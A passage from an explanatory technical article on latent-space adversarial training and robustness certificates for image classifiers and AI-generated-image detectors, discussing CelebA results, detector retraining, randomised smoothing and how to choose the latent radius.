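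For CelebA, they trained classifiers to recognise four attributes and tested them on unaltered photographs.

| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 90.2% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Pixel attacks, budget 4/255 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 81.4% | 76.6% |
| Pixel attacks, budget 8/255 | 95.2% | 89.3% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| RandMix | 96.7% | 90.4% | 84.5% | 76.4% |
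| AdvMix | 97.6% | 92.3% | 85.7% | 79.5% |

AdvMix has the highest accuracy on all four. Pixel training improved the smile classifier's accuracy at the smaller budget, although Gowal and colleagues write that it consistently lowers accuracy. They suggest that AdvMix does well because fine style differs slightly between CelebA's training and test photographs.

### Detectors for AI-generated images

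Latent training has recently helped detectors tell generated images from real ones. A detector trained on images from one generator often misses images from another. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) suspected that detectors rely partly on patterns left by the random noise from which a diffusion model starts.

To test this, they used the detector's gradients to change the starting noise, keeping the prompt and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fixed, until the detector classified the image as real. The search could take up to 100 steps and had no limit on latent distance. They collected six successful images for each of 1,000 prompts of the form "photo of a" followed by an object, and retrained the detector with these 6,000 images labelled as generated. Unlike the training step of Stutz and colleagues, this search runs once,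 before retraining, so it doesn't adapt as the detector changes.

Their best detector adapts CLIP, a large pretrained image model, by training a small set of added weights (LoRA). It averaged 94.6 per cent accuracy on test images from eight generators. They also trained the same kind of detector on three types of pixel attack, each at three budgets, and these versions averaged between 81.8 and 83.5 per cent. The baseline without adversarial training averaged 79.2 per cent.

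The comparison between latent and pixel training is more reliable than the comparison with the baseline, because both used LoRA. The baseline had only a linear layer on top of CLIP, and when Zhou and colleagues retrained just that layer on the latent examples, the average was 84.1. The comparisons don't include a LoRA detector trained without adversarial examples, or one given 6,000 extra ordinary images from the same prompts, so some of the 15-point improvement may come from the added weights or the extra images rather than the search.

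Retraining can also make a detector worse on the generator it was originally trained on. A ResNet-50 detector improved from 70.2 to 74.1 per cent on average, but fell from 99.3 to 84.1 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

On a new set of images from more recent generators, the best detector scored 96.8 per cent and the next best 73.5. Some other detectors scored below 1 per cent on parts of this set, which suggests that it contains only generated images. If so, a detector that labelled every image as generated would score 100 per cent. On Chameleon, a collection that includes real photographs, the same best detector caught only 33.9 per cent of the generated images and accepted 90.2 per cent of the real ones.

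Zhou and colleagues then attacked the retrained detectors with a fresh latent search on 100 prompts. The search succeeded for 75 per cent of prompts against the baseline, 57 per cent against the retrained linear layer and 25 per cent against the LoRA detector. Fooling the LoRA detector also took more steps.

### What a latent certificate proves

These accuracies under attack measure only how often a particular search failed to find an error, whereas a certificate proves that no error exists within a given latent region. To obtain a certificate, a verifier treats the generator and classifier as a single function of the latent code and bounds that function's output over the region.

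Take the three-pixel generator from earlier, whose first two pixels are $0.3\,z_1$ and $0.4\,z_1$, and a classifier whose margin for the right label is $1 + 2x_1 - 3x_2$. A positive margin means the classifier is right. Substituting the pixels gives

$$1 + 2(0.3\,z_1) - 3(0.4\,z_1) = 1 - 0.6\,z_1.$$

The margin stays positive for every latent change shorter than about 1.67 from the code $(0, 0)$, so the classifier is provably right for every code within that distance of it.

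Real networks are not linear, so a verifier has to approximate, and a loose approximation can fail to prove a guarantee that holds. Within a radius of 1, the first pixel lies between −0.3 and 0.3 and the second between −0.4 and 0.4. A verifier that treats the pixels as independent assumes the first can be at its lowest while the second is at its highest, which gives a margin of $1 - 0.6 - 1.2 = -0.8$. It therefore can't certify the ball, even though the true minimum margin is 0.4.

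Decoders that end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes each pixel value between 0 and 1, loosen the bounds further. In a chapter on certifying robustness against real-world distribution shifts, Robey encloses S-shaped functions between straight lines and tightens the lines where the first bounds are too loose. The chapter reports verified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Wong and Kolter certify classifiers by randomised smoothing, which needs no bounds on the network's inner workings. The smoothed classifier adds normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to the code many times and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$ under the noise, it can't change for any latent shift shorter than

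$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 1$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is 2.33.

Certifying a large radius requires a lot of noise. Even if 100,000 noisy samples all give the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that $p$ is above 0.99993, which gives $R = 3.8\,s$. Certifying the radius of 10.2 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2.7 in every factor, nearly three times the spread of the codes under the prior. At that level, the decoder would mostly receive codes unlike those it was trained on.

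Latent smoothing is also harder to apply in operation than pixel smoothing. A defender can add pixel noise to any incoming image, but latent smoothing needs a known code for a known source, and the defender receives only the finished image. The certificate is therefore more useful for evaluating a classifier on a test set than for protecting it in operation.

Neither kind of certificate covers images outside the generator's range. In the three-pixel example, the certified ball allows pixel changes of up to about 0.83 in L2 norm, but raising the second pixel alone by 0.4 gives a margin of −0.2 and fools the classifier. An attacker can create this image by editing pixels directly, even though the generator can't produce it because it always moves the first two pixels together.

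The certificate may not even cover the source, which the generator reproduces only approximately, and it holds for one generator only.

### Choosing the radius

If the ball of allowed latent changes is too large, it contains images whose true label has changed, and training then teaches the classifier the wrong label for them. Suppose a single generator draws both 5s and 6s from standard normal codes, and the true boundary between them is flat and passes through the origin. A ball of radius 0.3 crosses the boundary for about 24 per cent of codes, and a ball of radius 1 does so for about 68 per cent. For each of those codes, the objective penalises the classifier for correctly recognising images of the other digit.

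Stutz and colleagues rely on their separate generator for each class to prevent this. Wong and Kolter take the radius from data. They encode held-out pairs and choose the smallest ball that contains all of them:

$$\epsilon = \max_i \|u_i\|_2, \qquad u_i = \frac{m_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)},$$

where $m_i$ is the encoder's mean for the $i$th pair. Dividing by $\sigma(x_i)$ lets each factor move in proportion to how much it normally varies for that source, although equal steps can still change the image by unequal amounts.

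They choose the maximum because they consider leaving out real threats worse than including some unwanted images. But the maximum depends on the most extreme pair. For the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, they give 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encodings, so a ball that holds every pair needs a radius at least 2.6 times as large as one that holds half of them. Adding fog to a picture of a horse doesn't change its label, so the pairs themselves keep their labels, but nothing guarantees the same for every other code in so large a ball.

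AdvMix varies fine style, which Gowal and colleagues assume never affects the label. This is plausible for smiling, but their examples of altered properties include make-up and skin tone, and CelebA has labels for heavy make-up and pale skin. They withheld the names of the other three attributes because of their sensitive connotations, so readers can't judge whether the assumption holds for those.

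Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, move the classifier's own internal features straight towards and across the boundary between two classes, decode the result into an image, and train on it with the original label. They expect a person to still see the original class when the prediction first changes. However, this method carries a greater risk of wrong labels, because a longer step could produce a real member of the other class.

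Detectors for generated images don't have this problem. Stable Diffusion's output is a generated image whatever the starting noise, so its label can't change. The search by Zhou, He and colleagues therefore didn't need a radius.

Elsewhere, accuracy on unaltered images is an indirect check on whether the altered images keep their labels, because training on many wrong labels should lower it. Worst-case training lowered the accuracy of Wong and Kolter's classifier on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by only 0.6 points, and AdvMix improved accuracy on all four face attributes. The check is not very sensitive, since a classifier can still be accurate when some of its training labels are wrong, if most are right. Asking people to label images from the edge of the ball, at several radii, would show directly where the labels begin to change.
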